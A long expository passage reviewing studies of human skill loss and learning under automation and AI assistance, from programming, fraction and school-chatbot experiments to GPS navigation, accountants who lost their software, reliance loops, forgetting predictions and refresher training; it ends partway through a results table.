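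People who chose to ask for help finished at 3.42 correct objects per minute, compared with 3.86 for the others. But 33 of the 82 people who could ask never did, perhaps because they found the puzzles easier. The number of requests didn't predict improvement once Wu and colleagues allowed for starting ability. The link between working alone and improving was clearer, although its 95% credible interval (0.002 to 0.246) barely excluded zero. Someone who tries hard before asking may therefore learn more than someone who asks immediately, even if both make the same number of requests.

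### A programming library nobody knew

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a skill that participants had yet to learn, unlike fractions, which adults already know. They recruited 52 programmers who said they had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Everyone could read instructions and search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution.

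Immediately afterwards, the participants took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the control group 67%, according to Scientific American. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 17%, but their difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is about 15 percentage points. The difference is large for such a short session (*d* = 0.74, *p* = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although all of its members finished the second task and four of the 26 controls didn't.

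The people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to work out how to fix them. The gap between the groups was largest on questions about finding faults in code. These findings suggest that the AI group missed out on practice at finding and fixing errors. Reduced effort may also have contributed, because participants were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible. Some in the AI group said afterwards that they had felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention.

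Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of people's screens and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it take over | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix problems repeatedly | 4 | 24% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% |
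| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |

The groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the AI, as did the people who asked for fraction answers. A curious programmer might both ask for explanations and learn more from them. The people who had the AI fix their problems were also the slowest, taking 31 minutes on average, so they may have been struggling from the start.

Some participants in online experiments use AI even when they are assigned to work without it. In Shen and Tamkin's earlier trials on one recruitment platform, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stronger warning. Shen and Tamkin switched platforms and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other AI tools, but some in either group may have done so, which could have made the measured gap larger or smaller than the true one.

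### Lost skill and skill never acquired

The participants in Shen and Tamkin's study had never used Trio, so they couldn't lose the ability to use it. Both groups probably knew more about Trio after the session than before, but the AI group had learned less. Shen and Tamkin still call this an "erosion" of skills, and Scientific American presents it as evidence on whether programmers are losing skills. It would also count as deskilling by Wang and Baiocchi's measure.

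Even among programmers with seven or more years of experience, the controls learned more about the new library than those who had AI help.

A case from accounting looks more like lost skill. Scientific American describes research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila on accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Forgetting is more plausible after ten years than after ten minutes, but measuring the loss would have required testing the same accountants before the system arrived.

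School students often fall between the two cases, because they have met a topic but not yet mastered it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; journal version 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic from earlier in the course, and students practised it, then took an exam without notes or laptops. The researchers assigned some classes to practise with a chatbot based on GPT-4 and others with only books and notes.

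Classes with the chatbot scored 48% higher than the controls during practice and 17% lower in the exam. That 17% is a drop of only 5.4 points out of 100, from the controls' average of 32.1, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The drop is about 0.2 standard deviations, the same as the gap in Liu and colleagues' Experiment 2.

Missed practice would explain these results well. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so students who had worked through the practice were better prepared. The most common message to the chatbot was "What is the answer?" Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, which makes low effort in the exam less likely. Students also knew the exam was coming, so losing the chatbot would have been little surprise. In other classes, a version of the chatbot designed to give hints instead of answers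 left exam scores almost unchanged.

Students might also have learned wrong methods, because the chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues checked whether students did worse on an exam problem when the chatbot was more often wrong about the matching practice problem. They found no clear effect for logic errors and weak evidence of one for arithmetic errors. They concluded that students had mainly used the chatbot as a substitute for doing the work.

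### Studies with no loss, or a gain

AI help doesn't always leave people worse off. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people did better while they had AI, but their performance in the unaided rounds afterwards was not reliably different from that of the controls. Among 97 participants, those who had done best with AI tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31). One explanation is that people who let the AI do more of the work got the best results, but the correlation can't establish that.

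*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. The help consisted of worked solutions, which people could study before trying another problem. A student who copies an answer from a chatbot may not study the solution.

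The best evidence that a benefit can last comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In the experiment, 210 American undergraduates had 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students could use ChatGPT and other AI tools in half of the computer rooms but not in the rest. On tests taken without AI, those with access scored 0.25 standard deviations higher immediately afterwards and 0.27 higher about a week later.

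These students mostly used AI to learn about the topic. Of those with access, 44% used it to explain difficult ideas and 16% to draft text. They spent 10% less time drafting and more time reading and looking things up. Because the test measured knowledge of the topic, AI may have saved them work that mattered less for it. Bastani's students, by contrast, skipped the calculations they would need in the exam.

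Contractor and Reyes also found that students who had used AI broke the rules more often during the test, so cheating may account for some of the immediate gain. The result a week later is a useful check, although some students might have cheated again.

### Testing again after days or weeks

Few experiments of this kind retest people later, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that the existing studies can't replace a delayed test. Liu and colleagues cite a delayed test by Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting deficits. This is another case of weaker learning, and it provides little evidence about skills that people already had.

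*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were real. In sessions two weeks apart, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new ones alone. Accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Accuracy before the chat fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7).

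If people had lost the ability to spot false news, they should have done badly at the start of the session too. The difference suggests that much of the fall was temporary, perhaps because they were tired or had got used to the chatbot checking the facts. However, the interval includes a large lasting loss. The study also had no group that judged the news for four weeks without AI, so boredom or harder items could explain part of the decline.

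Learning can also suffer over a much longer period. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from a mathematics platform covering nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems by how easily AI could solve them and by whether students worked under supervision, and concluded that AI had reduced both study time and learning. This was not an experiment, so other changes in how students worked could have contributed. The records also concern knowledge that students were still building. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that current data can't show whether AI is weakening skill formation across the population, because records of AI use don't include tests of what people can do alone.

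A delayed retest of the fraction experiment would need a third group that did nothing related to fractions while the others practised. Liu and colleagues compared people who used AI with people who practised, so they couldn't tell whether using the AI did any harm beyond the missed practice. Suppose researchers tested all three groups a week later, using people who hadn't taken the first test:

| Result after a week | Likely explanation |
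|---|---|
| Controls ahead, AI group level with the idle group | The AI group missed useful practice |
| All three groups level | The first gap came from reduced effort or the sudden loss of the AI, or the benefit of practice had faded |
| AI group behind the idle group | Using AI did lasting harm beyond the missed practice |

If all three groups scored the same a week later, having also tested the idle group on the first day would help explain why. If the AI group had matched the idle group that day, the controls had probably improved with practice and lost the gain within a week. If the AI group had scored below the idle group and then caught up, its low first score would more likely be due to reduced effort or the sudden loss of the AI.

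## Whether constant availability speeds the loss, and why people misjudge it

Testing people again after a week would show whether a deficit lasts, but not whether it grows with continued use of the automation. The idea that skill loss accelerates when automation is always available is a claim about growth, and "accelerates" can describe three patterns. Heavy users may have lost more skill than light users by a certain date. They may be losing it faster, in points per month. Or their monthly loss may be increasing, which is the only pattern that is strictly acceleration, so that they lose more in June than they did in May.

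The invented scores below show why these patterns need different evidence.

| Access to automation | Start | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Constant, with a steady loss | 100 | 94 | 88 |
| Constant, with a growing loss | 100 | 97 | 88 |

On a single test at six months, people with constant access would be six points behind. But they might have started behind, so researchers would need random assignment or an earlier test to show that they had lost more skill. Researchers must also know how long each person has used the automation to show that they lost skill faster, because someone who has used it for two years may have lost twice as much as someone who has used it for one, at the same monthly rate. Showing that the loss is speeding up requires tests on at least three dates, since both groups with constant access go from 100 to 88 and differ only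 on the three-month test.

The direct comparisons of constant and occasional access are weak. Volz's flight-planning experiment was too small to show whether students who used the tablet in alternate sessions kept more skill than those who used it three times in a row. In the colonoscopy studies, unaided detection fell among Polish doctors who had AI on some days, but did not change significantly among Norwegian doctors who had used it throughout one phase. If constant availability speeds the loss, the Norwegian doctors should have declined more, but the studies differed in too many other ways to test this.

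Having an aid always available reduces people's practice only if they use it, and they may not. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, many of the people who could ask for help never did.

### How reliance could feed on itself

Skill loss could speed up if relying on automation leads people to rely on it more. In the proposed loop, an aid gives good results, so people let it do more of their work. With less practice, their skill weakens and they become less confident of managing alone. The aid then looks better by comparison, and they hand over still more. As long as the share they hand over keeps growing, they lose more practice each month than the month before.

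John Lee's thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), which Neville Moray supervised, reported four experiments on the link between confidence and reliance. People ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers. They rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. When the plant developed faults, their trust changed gradually over several trials. In the fourth experiment, people checked the automation more often when they didn't trust it.

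Trust and self-confidence together helped to predict when people used the automatic controllers. Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, summarise Lee and Moray's 1994 finding that people often do without automation when their confidence in doing the task exceeds their trust in the automation. A pilot who trusts the autopilot a little less than their own flying would tend to fly by hand. If their confidence then slipped slightly, they might start using the autopilot.

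In Lee's second experiment, a statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias for or against automation explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three controllers. Those figures overstate the role of trust and self-confidence because they include the personal biases, and also because models of this type use what happened earlier to predict what happens next, and people tend to keep doing what they were doing.

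The experiments support only one step of the loop, that low confidence leads to greater reliance. The thesis abstract reports no measure of skill loss, so it doesn't show that people who used the controllers got worse at manual control, or that those who got worse became less confident.

If the loop does work this way, differences in skill between people should grow. Suppose two pilots trust the autopilot equally, but one is slightly more confident in their own flying. That pilot keeps flying by hand and stays in practice, while the other leaves the flying to the autopilot and loses skill. After a few years, their skills could differ greatly. Researchers looking for the loop should therefore check whether scores spread out over time, as well as whether the average falls.

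The loop can also run in reverse. When an aid fails obviously, people trust it less, so they do more of the work themselves and regain some practice. Reliance is most likely to keep growing when the automation rarely fails, or when people don't notice its failures.

### When the loop speeds up the loss

A simple calculation shows what the loop can and can't do. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real skill. Skill starts at 100 points, and each month it falls by 4 points times the share of the work that the automation does:

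$$S_{t+1} = S_t - 4a_t$$

Here *S* is the person's skill, *t* is the time in months, and *a* is the share of the work that is automated, from 0 to 1. The table follows three people. The first leaves half of the work to the automation throughout. The second starts at half and hands over another 10 percentage points each month, reaching 100% in the sixth month. The third hands over all of the work from the start.

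| Months | Steady 50% | Rising from 50% to 100% | Steady 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| 2 | 96 | 95.6 | 92 |
| 3 | 94 | 92.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 92 | 89.6 | 84 |
| 5 | 90 | 86 | 80 |
| 6 | 88 | 82 | 76 |
| 7 | 86 | 78 | 72 |

The person who gradually hands over more work loses 2 points in the first month, 2.4 in the second and 4 in the sixth. After that, the share handed over can't rise further, so the loss stays at 4 points a month. The loop speeds up the loss only while reliance is rising.

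People who hand over all their work to automation at once lose the most skill and lose it fastest, but their rate of loss never increases. If constant availability leads people to stop doing the work immediately, their skill should decline quickly and steadily. The decline would speed up only if they gave up the work gradually.

Real skills may also fade more slowly as less remains to lose. If the same person lost 4% of their remaining skill each month, multiplied by the share of work that is automated, the monthly loss would peak at about 3.5 points in the sixth month and then shrink. The students at Delft and those in Volz's experiment lost skill quickly at first and more slowly later, and Tatel's pooled results on disuse showed no sign of accelerating loss. The loss would visibly accelerate only if rising reliance outweighed any such slowing.

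Even a real acceleration would be hard to detect. The person whose reliance rises loses 7.2 points in the first three months and 10.8 in the next three, only 3.6 points more. If each test score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, researchers would need to test about 90 such people on all three dates to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would need more people if the pattern of loss varied from person to person, or if taking the tests counted as practice.

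### Accountants who lost their software

The most detailed account of such a loop comes from studies of an accounting firm in Finland. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when the firm dropped a program its accountants had relied on for years. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) returns to the case with more interviews.

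The program dealt with fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and vehicles, whose cost a company writes off over several years. In Finland, the amount written off in a company's accounts can differ from the amount written off for tax, and accountants must track the difference from year to year. The firm's accountants entered each asset's price and write-off method, and the program did the calculations and filled in the tax forms.

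In 2015 the firm replaced the program with a general accounting system that didn't do this work. The accountants had to use spreadsheets, and found they no longer knew how to do parts of the job. For a time nobody recorded the differences between the accounts and the tax figures, because the accountants hadn't realised the old program had been doing it. According to the 2023 paper, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatched balance sheets some months after the change, while an accountant quoted in the 2018 report says it took a year to notice the problem. The firm had to bring in consultants from the old program's supplier to correct the figures.

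The 2023 paper describes how the accountants gradually withdrew from the work. They stopped following how the program reached its results and rarely opened the feature that explained its calculations. They lost interest in keeping up with tax rules, and one recalled tuning out during internal training because the program would handle any changes. They also sent the program's reports to the tax agency without examining them, although they were legally responsible for their contents.

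Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a loop that starts with a burdensome task. People can make the task easier by slowly mastering it, or get immediate relief by letting software do it. If they choose the software and it works, they assume all is well and pay less attention. Their skill fades, which would make the task even harder by hand, so the software becomes more attractive. The researchers compare this to drinking coffee to cope with tiredness, which works immediately but does nothing about poor sleep.

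The firm's managers were in a similar loop, because they saw good results and had little reason to insist on training. They made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching them to colleagues, and only encouraged the others to attend outside courses. That employee left soon after the decision to drop the program, and the firm lost much of its remaining expertise.

The evidence that the accountants had lost skill comes mostly from what they and their managers said. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, some of whom worked elsewhere, but gave no skill tests. According to the 2018 report, the researchers could find only three employees who had used both systems. One of the three had not done this work before the old program arrived and so couldn't have forgotten how to do it by hand. The 2023 paper says that two accountants who joined around that time had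 experience with standard cases but had never learned the finer points as well as an older colleague.

The accountants' knowledge could also have gone out of date even if they had forgotten nothing. One of them said that the regulations changed every year, so someone who remembered everything from before the program would still have struggled in 2015. Lost skills, outdated knowledge and skills never learned probably all contributed, but the interviews can't show how much each mattered.

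The two papers give different figures for how long the accountants used the program. The 2018 report says over a decade, as does Scientific American, while the 2023 paper says seven years, from 2008 to 2015. Nobody measured the accountants' skill during that time. They could have lost most of it in the first year or the last, so the case gives no evidence that their loss sped up.

The interviews also can't confirm the loop, because the researchers used them to build the model. Professional accountants later assessed the model and found it understandable and relevant to their work, which makes it more plausible but doesn't show that each step causes the next.

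If the loss did speed up, the reason was probably a gradual change in the accountants' attention. The program took over most of the calculation when it arrived, so their practice at calculating must have dropped almost at once. But they may have kept checking its reports for a while and stopped only as their trust grew. Their practice at judging whether a figure made sense would then have declined more slowly, and that skill could have faded at an increasing rate.

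### Three years with satellite navigation

Drivers who use satellite navigation provide better evidence on whether the amount of use matters, because researchers have measured both their use and their ability. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35. They used detailed questions to estimate how many hours each driver had spent using GPS.

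The drivers explored two virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks. In one, 12 paths led from a central platform. The drivers saw two paths at a time and learned which one held an object. They could learn where the object was in relation to the landmarks, or just learn a turn, such as going left on seeing the pyramids. The researchers then paired the paths differently, so that the learned turn led to the wrong place. In the other maze, the drivers found objects along eight paths and then drew a map from memory.

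Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did worse on five of 11 measures, including how many landmarks they noticed and how well they drew maps. The correlations were small, between −0.20 and −0.26, so GPS use could account for only about 4% to 7% of the differences between drivers. Lifetime hours also depend on both how heavily people use GPS and how long they have had it, so these results can't show that heavy users lose skill faster.

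About three years later, 13 of the drivers repeated the tests. Those who had used GPS for more hours in the meantime showed a worse change on three of the 11 measures, including their maps (correlation −0.52). Those whose reliance on GPS had risen most showed a worse change on four. This is evidence that heavier users lost skill faster, because the gap between tests was roughly the same for everyone.

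This evidence is fragile, however, because it comes from only 13 people. Dahmani and Bohbot used one-sided intervals, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. Only four of those seven results would be significant by a standard two-sided calculation from the published correlations. That is still more than the one or so that chance would produce in 22 comparisons, but the measures overlap, and one or two unusual drivers could affect several of them.

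The correlations also don't show how much anyone declined. Heavier GPS use would still have correlated with a worse change if light users had improved on their second visit to the mazes and heavy users had stayed the same. Dahmani and Bohbot tested the drivers on only two dates, so their results can't show whether the loss was speeding up. The drivers' reliance on GPS rose between the visits by an average of 5.5 points on a seven-question scale, so at least one condition for the loop was present.

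Drivers who are bad at finding their way may simply use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this explanation because drivers who used GPS more didn't rate their sense of direction as worse. But those ratings didn't reliably predict how people did in the mazes. Drivers who rated themselves highly did no better in the eight-path maze. In the other maze, they learned the paths faster but did worse when the researchers paired the paths differently. People with poor spatial memory could have relied more on GPS without thinking of themselves as bad navigators.

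The follow-up has the same weakness. The correlation between hours of GPS use and change in self-rated sense of direction was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.92 to 0.98. Because that range includes almost every possible relationship, the result can't support the argument that people whose navigation was declining had not turned to GPS. Topete, He and colleagues noted in *How is GPS used?* (2024) that little research had yet examined how GPS use relates to people's ability to navigate without it.

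Research on other technologies weakens the case that more use always means more loss. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. They also cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

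These findings are only loosely relevant to a pilot or radiologist. Older people whose minds are failing may stop using computers, which would make technology look protective. A general test of thinking could also miss the loss of a particular skill. The classroom studies were of students who were still learning, and a teacher often decided when they could use the calculator. Still, these studies suggest that how much people use a tool matters less than which parts of the work they stop doing.

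### How badly people predict forgetting

The other part of the claim is that skills decline sooner than people expect. Testing it requires people's predictions of the decline, and psychologists have collected many predictions about memory.

In *Predicting One's Own Forgetting*, Koriat, Bjork and colleagues (2004) had 60 students in Haifa study 60 word pairs for four seconds each. The students knew whether their test would come immediately, the next day or a week later. After each pair, they estimated the chance that they would remember the second word when they saw the first.

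| Time of test | Predicted | Remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 52% | 53% |
| Next day | 50% | 29% |
| After a week | 54% | 18% |

The students tested immediately predicted their scores almost perfectly. Those tested a week later remembered only a third as much, but their predictions were no lower. At the end of the list, the students also estimated how many of the 60 pairs they would remember. These estimates were lower (37% for the immediate test and 43% for the test a week later), but the students again did not allow for forgetting.

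The students who were tested immediately expected to remember 76% of pairs with related words and 27% of the others, and they remembered 75% and 29%. Koriat and colleagues suggest that people judge their memory by how easily a word comes to mind while they study it. That ease is a good guide to which words are harder, but it is the same whether the test is in five minutes or a week.

People know that they forget, and can use that knowledge if the question prompts them to. When the researchers asked for estimates at several intervals, people's forecasts closely matched how much others had remembered. Asking people how much they would forget, rather than remember, also made them take forgetting into account. Whether a loss comes sooner than people expect therefore depends partly on how researchers ask the question.

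How badly people misjudge the loss also depends on the skill. Someone who expects no loss after a week would be badly wrong about word pairs, but nearly right about the motor skills in Tatel's analysis of older studies, where accuracy fell only slightly in the first week. The students in this experiment also had only four seconds with each pair, while a surgeon has used their knowledge of anatomy for years. The experiment shows that people can fail to allow for time, but not how wrong an expert would be about a skill they have practised for decades.

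Researchers can misjudge the timing too. The Delft students seemed to lose flying skill sooner than Wijlens and colleagues had expected. But the students had no automation, and nobody compared the result with the students' own expectations.

### Why people may not notice a decline

People who work with automation may also misjudge their skill because they usually see only the results they get with its help. A radiologist may find a tumour obvious once the AI has marked it, but can't easily tell how hard it would have been to find without help. If people judge their skill by how easily the work goes, as the students judged their memory, a good assistant will make them feel more skilled than they are.

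The combined results of a radiologist and an AI can hide a large loss in the radiologist's skill. Suppose the AI marks 90% of tumours, and the radiologist accepts those marks and finds 80% of the rest. Together they find 98%. If the radiologist's share of the rest falls to 60%, they still find 96%, so they miss only two more tumours in every hundred. A radiologist who sees ten patients with cancer a year would miss one more in about five years, and might not learn of it for some time.

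Macnamara and colleagues argue that learners can also mistake the AI's understanding for their own. Learners may think they could explain something they have only seen the AI explain, or believe they have considered every possibility when they have considered only those the AI offered. They may also take the AI to be objective, overlooking biases from its developers or training data. The argument is plausible, but the researchers present no new data, and they list people's awareness of their own decline as a question for research.

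The Finnish accountants fit this argument. One recalled having "no worries whatsoever" while the program was working, and their team leader said that nobody had recognised the risk. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, told Athow (2025) in *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating…* that the program was in a way "too perfect". While it worked, the firm had no problem to investigate. The researchers learned of the lost skills only because an accountant mentioned the program's removal in passing, and Penttinen said that firms rarely let outsiders study such failures. Other firms may have lost skills without anyone knowing, but we can't tell how many from one unusual case.

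Many health workers already worry about losing skills to AI, including 77% of the physicians in an American survey that Scientific American reported. Their worry makes it hard to argue that professionals are unaware of the danger, and suggests that some might expect a decline sooner than it comes.

But a physician can worry that AI erodes skills in general without noticing a decline in their own. People also predict forgetting better when a question draws their attention to it, as a survey about losing skills does. The same physicians might not think about skill loss on an ordinary day when the AI is working well. The reported figure also doesn't show how much skill the physicians expected to lose or how soon, so researchers can't compare it with a measured decline.

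None of the studies described above compares people's forecasts of their own decline under automation with the decline that followed. Volz's interviews came closest, since pilots said which skills they expected to suffer from lack of practice, but not how soon. To test the claim, researchers could ask radiologists, before AI arrives, to predict their unaided detection rate after one, three, six and 12 months. Different radiologists would then take an unaided test at each date. The researchers should ask some forecasters about only one date, because people who consider several may make unusually good forecasts.

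If people really don't notice their decline, the reliance loop is less likely to take the form that Lee and Moray's work suggests. A radiologist who hasn't noticed their skill fading is still confident, so the loss gives them no new reason to rely on the AI. They might even switch it off when they shouldn't, though that would give them some practice. The loop could still work if people trusted the AI more each time it was right, or if they found unaided work tiring whenever they tried it. The accountants seem to have come to rely on their program because it kept working, since they noticed their lost skill only after the program was gone.

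## What slows or reverses the loss

People who don't notice a decline are unlikely to correct it themselves, so an employer, regulator or software designer usually has to plan the remedy. The right remedy depends on what went wrong. Someone whose attention has drifted needs a reason to check the gauges again, but someone who has forgotten a procedure needs to practise it, even if they watch the gauges closely.

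### Handing the task back for ten minutes

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports a follow-up to the gauge experiment, which tested whether a short spell of manual work would restore people's attention. As before, a computer monitored the gauges while participants did two other jobs by hand, this time over three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly did so. The control groups left it to the computer throughout.

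All the groups caught few of the computer's failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups then did the task manually for ten minutes. The session ran for about another 40 minutes after that, and both groups caught significantly more failures. The manual work therefore reduced omission errors, the only kind possible in this task.

Ten minutes of monitoring by hand probably renewed people's attention to the gauges more than it taught them anything. But the manual work may not have been essential. The control groups had no interruption, and Mackworth's watchers improved after a phone message. Giving people a different task for ten minutes would have shown whether the task had to involve the gauges.

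Returning the task only to people who are monitoring poorly would save manual work, but it is harder outside a laboratory. The experimenters had planned the computer's failures, so they knew which ones each person missed. A real system can't count missed failures it doesn't know about. Whoever runs it would have to plant harmless test faults or hand the task back to everyone on a schedule.

### Letting trainees see the automation fail

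Another way to keep people watching is to let them see the automation fail during training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 23 engineering students and the simulated space capsule. During practice, the capsule developed ten faults. For half of the students, the aid raised the alarm for all ten. For the rest, it missed two, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had caught. Both groups had heard that the aid could fail.

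The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and, at the very end, gave one wrong diagnosis.

| | Had only heard that the aid could fail | Had seen it miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The training greatly reduced omission errors at the first failure, although each group had only about ten people. By the second failure, the other group had nearly caught up, presumably because the first failure had taught them the same lesson. So the training helped about as much as experiencing one failure. That is valuable if the first failure could be a disaster, but much less so if the automation fails every week and people find out each time.

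Seeing missed alarms did not reduce commission errors. At the end of the session, 74% of the students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid instead gave wrong diagnoses during practice. Those trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the capsule any more closely when no alarm was on. People seem to lose trust only in the function they have seen fail, so trainers would have to show them every important kind of failure.

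More checking also doesn't prevent every error. A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings that contradicted it.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice can't overcome complacency and that training can't prevent automation bias. They are right that training can't eliminate the bias, but it has reduced particular errors. Skitka and colleagues reduced commission errors by teaching people about automation bias, and Bahner and colleagues reduced omission errors by letting students experience missed alarms. But Bahner and colleagues tested the students on the day of the training, so they couldn't tell whether the students would still be watchful after six months in which the aid never failed.

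### Refreshing a skill before people need it

Someone who has forgotten a procedure has to practise it again. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) ran three experiments on refresher training with 240 engineering students and analysed the results of 226. The students learned to start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. This took 13 or more steps, done in the right order and at the right time. Operators of automated plants rarely do this kind of job but still have to do it well.

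A week after the training, a quarter of the students practised four start-ups with the manual open. Another quarter did one start-up without the manual, as a test, and another answered questions about the procedure without operating the plant. The rest did none of these. A week later, everyone started the plant without help. The table shows their mistakes on the first attempt, as a share of all possible mistakes.

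| Procedure | No refresher | Practice | Test | Questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of steps | 53% | 26% | 39% | 42% |
| Steps that depend on temperature | 67% | 35% | 60% | 60% |
| Two sequences at once | 64% | 35% | 48% | 43% |

Practice roughly halved the mistakes in all three experiments. The other refreshers helped less, and hardly at all when the steps depended on temperature. But the practice group did four start-ups with instructions and the test group did one without, so this doesn't show that practising is a better method than testing. Frank and Kluge suggest that a test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, but they report that all three refreshers took about 30 minutes each.

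Even the students who practised lost some of their skill. With the fixed order of steps, they produced 207 litres of purified gas on their first attempt, compared with 329 at the end of training. Output from students without a refresher fell from 337 litres to 83. Both drops look larger than they were, because the training figure is each student's best of four attempts.

The students who practised had also used the plant a week before the final test, while those without a refresher had last used it two weeks before. The refresher may have slowed the students' forgetting, or it may have restored their skill without changing how fast they forgot it. To find out, researchers would have to compare the losses of students tested one week after the original training with those of students tested one week after the refresher. People can go longer between refreshers over time if each one slows forgetting,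 but will keep needing them at the same intervals if they only restore the skill.

### Why relearning is quicker

Refreshers can be short because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Frank and Kluge explain this with the psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's theory that learned knowledge stays in long-term memory but becomes harder to retrieve as newer or more frequently used memories compete with it. An operator who can't remember which valve to open next may still have the sequence stored, and a little practice makes it accessible again.

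A simpler explanation for some of the speed is that people have less to relearn. Someone who still has half of a skill would finish sooner even at their old learning rate. But the Delft students who stayed away for six months also closed a larger share of the remaining gap on each run than they had as beginners, which fits better with recovering something stored. They could also have remembered how they had learned the task, without remembering the skill itself.

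A refresher can only restore a skill that someone already had. The Finnish accountants who had once calculated write-offs by hand might have needed a few days of practice, but a colleague who had always used the program would have needed the full training. An employer who gives everyone the same short refresher will therefore help most the staff who used to do the work by hand.

### How often to practise

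Tatel's pooled data on disuse, in which occasional practice seemed to slow the loss of accuracy, allow a rough estimate of how often people need a refresher. If an employer will accept a loss of *L* standard deviations on the first attempt, the longest gap in months is

$$m = \frac{L - 0.25}{0.08}$$

This gives about three months for a loss of half a standard deviation and a little over six months for a loss of three-quarters of a standard deviation. The estimate assumes that each refresher fully restores the skill and that the skill fades at the average rate.

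Many skills don't fade at the average rate. On the fixed-order procedure, Frank and Kluge's students who had no refresher went from making 11% of the possible mistakes to making 53% in two weeks, so a three-month gap would be far too long for them. They had trained for only two hours, though, and an experienced operator would probably forget more slowly.

An employer could decide how often staff need to practise by testing different staff after one, three, six and 12 months without practice, then choosing the longest gap after which their first attempt is still good enough. The first attempt matters because, as with CPR, there may be no time to relearn the skill in an emergency.

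### Hints, points and feedback from an AI assistant

AI assistants could keep people practising by leaving them part of the work, for example by giving hints instead of answers. In the Turkish school experiment, hints prevented the drop in exam scores, but students who got them did no better than those who had only books and notes.

*Designing Against Deskilling* describes some of the drawbacks of hints. Withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent on the system, and anyone can get the answer from another chatbot. In older tutoring software, some learners kept asking for hints until the program revealed the solution, and they tended to learn less.

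The same paper reports an August 2026 experiment designed to change how often people asked for answers while keeping the answers available. In it, 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then worked on six new ones alone. During practice, most of them had an AI assistant that explained how to approach each problem and gave the full answer only if asked.

Some people also received feedback from a language model after each practice problem. The feedback described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice and suggested something to notice about their understanding. It didn't tell them to ask for less help. Others earned points for correct answers. They got ten points if they had asked for nothing or only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result and one if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.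 Another group received both feedback and points.

| Group | People | Practice problems on which they asked for the answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
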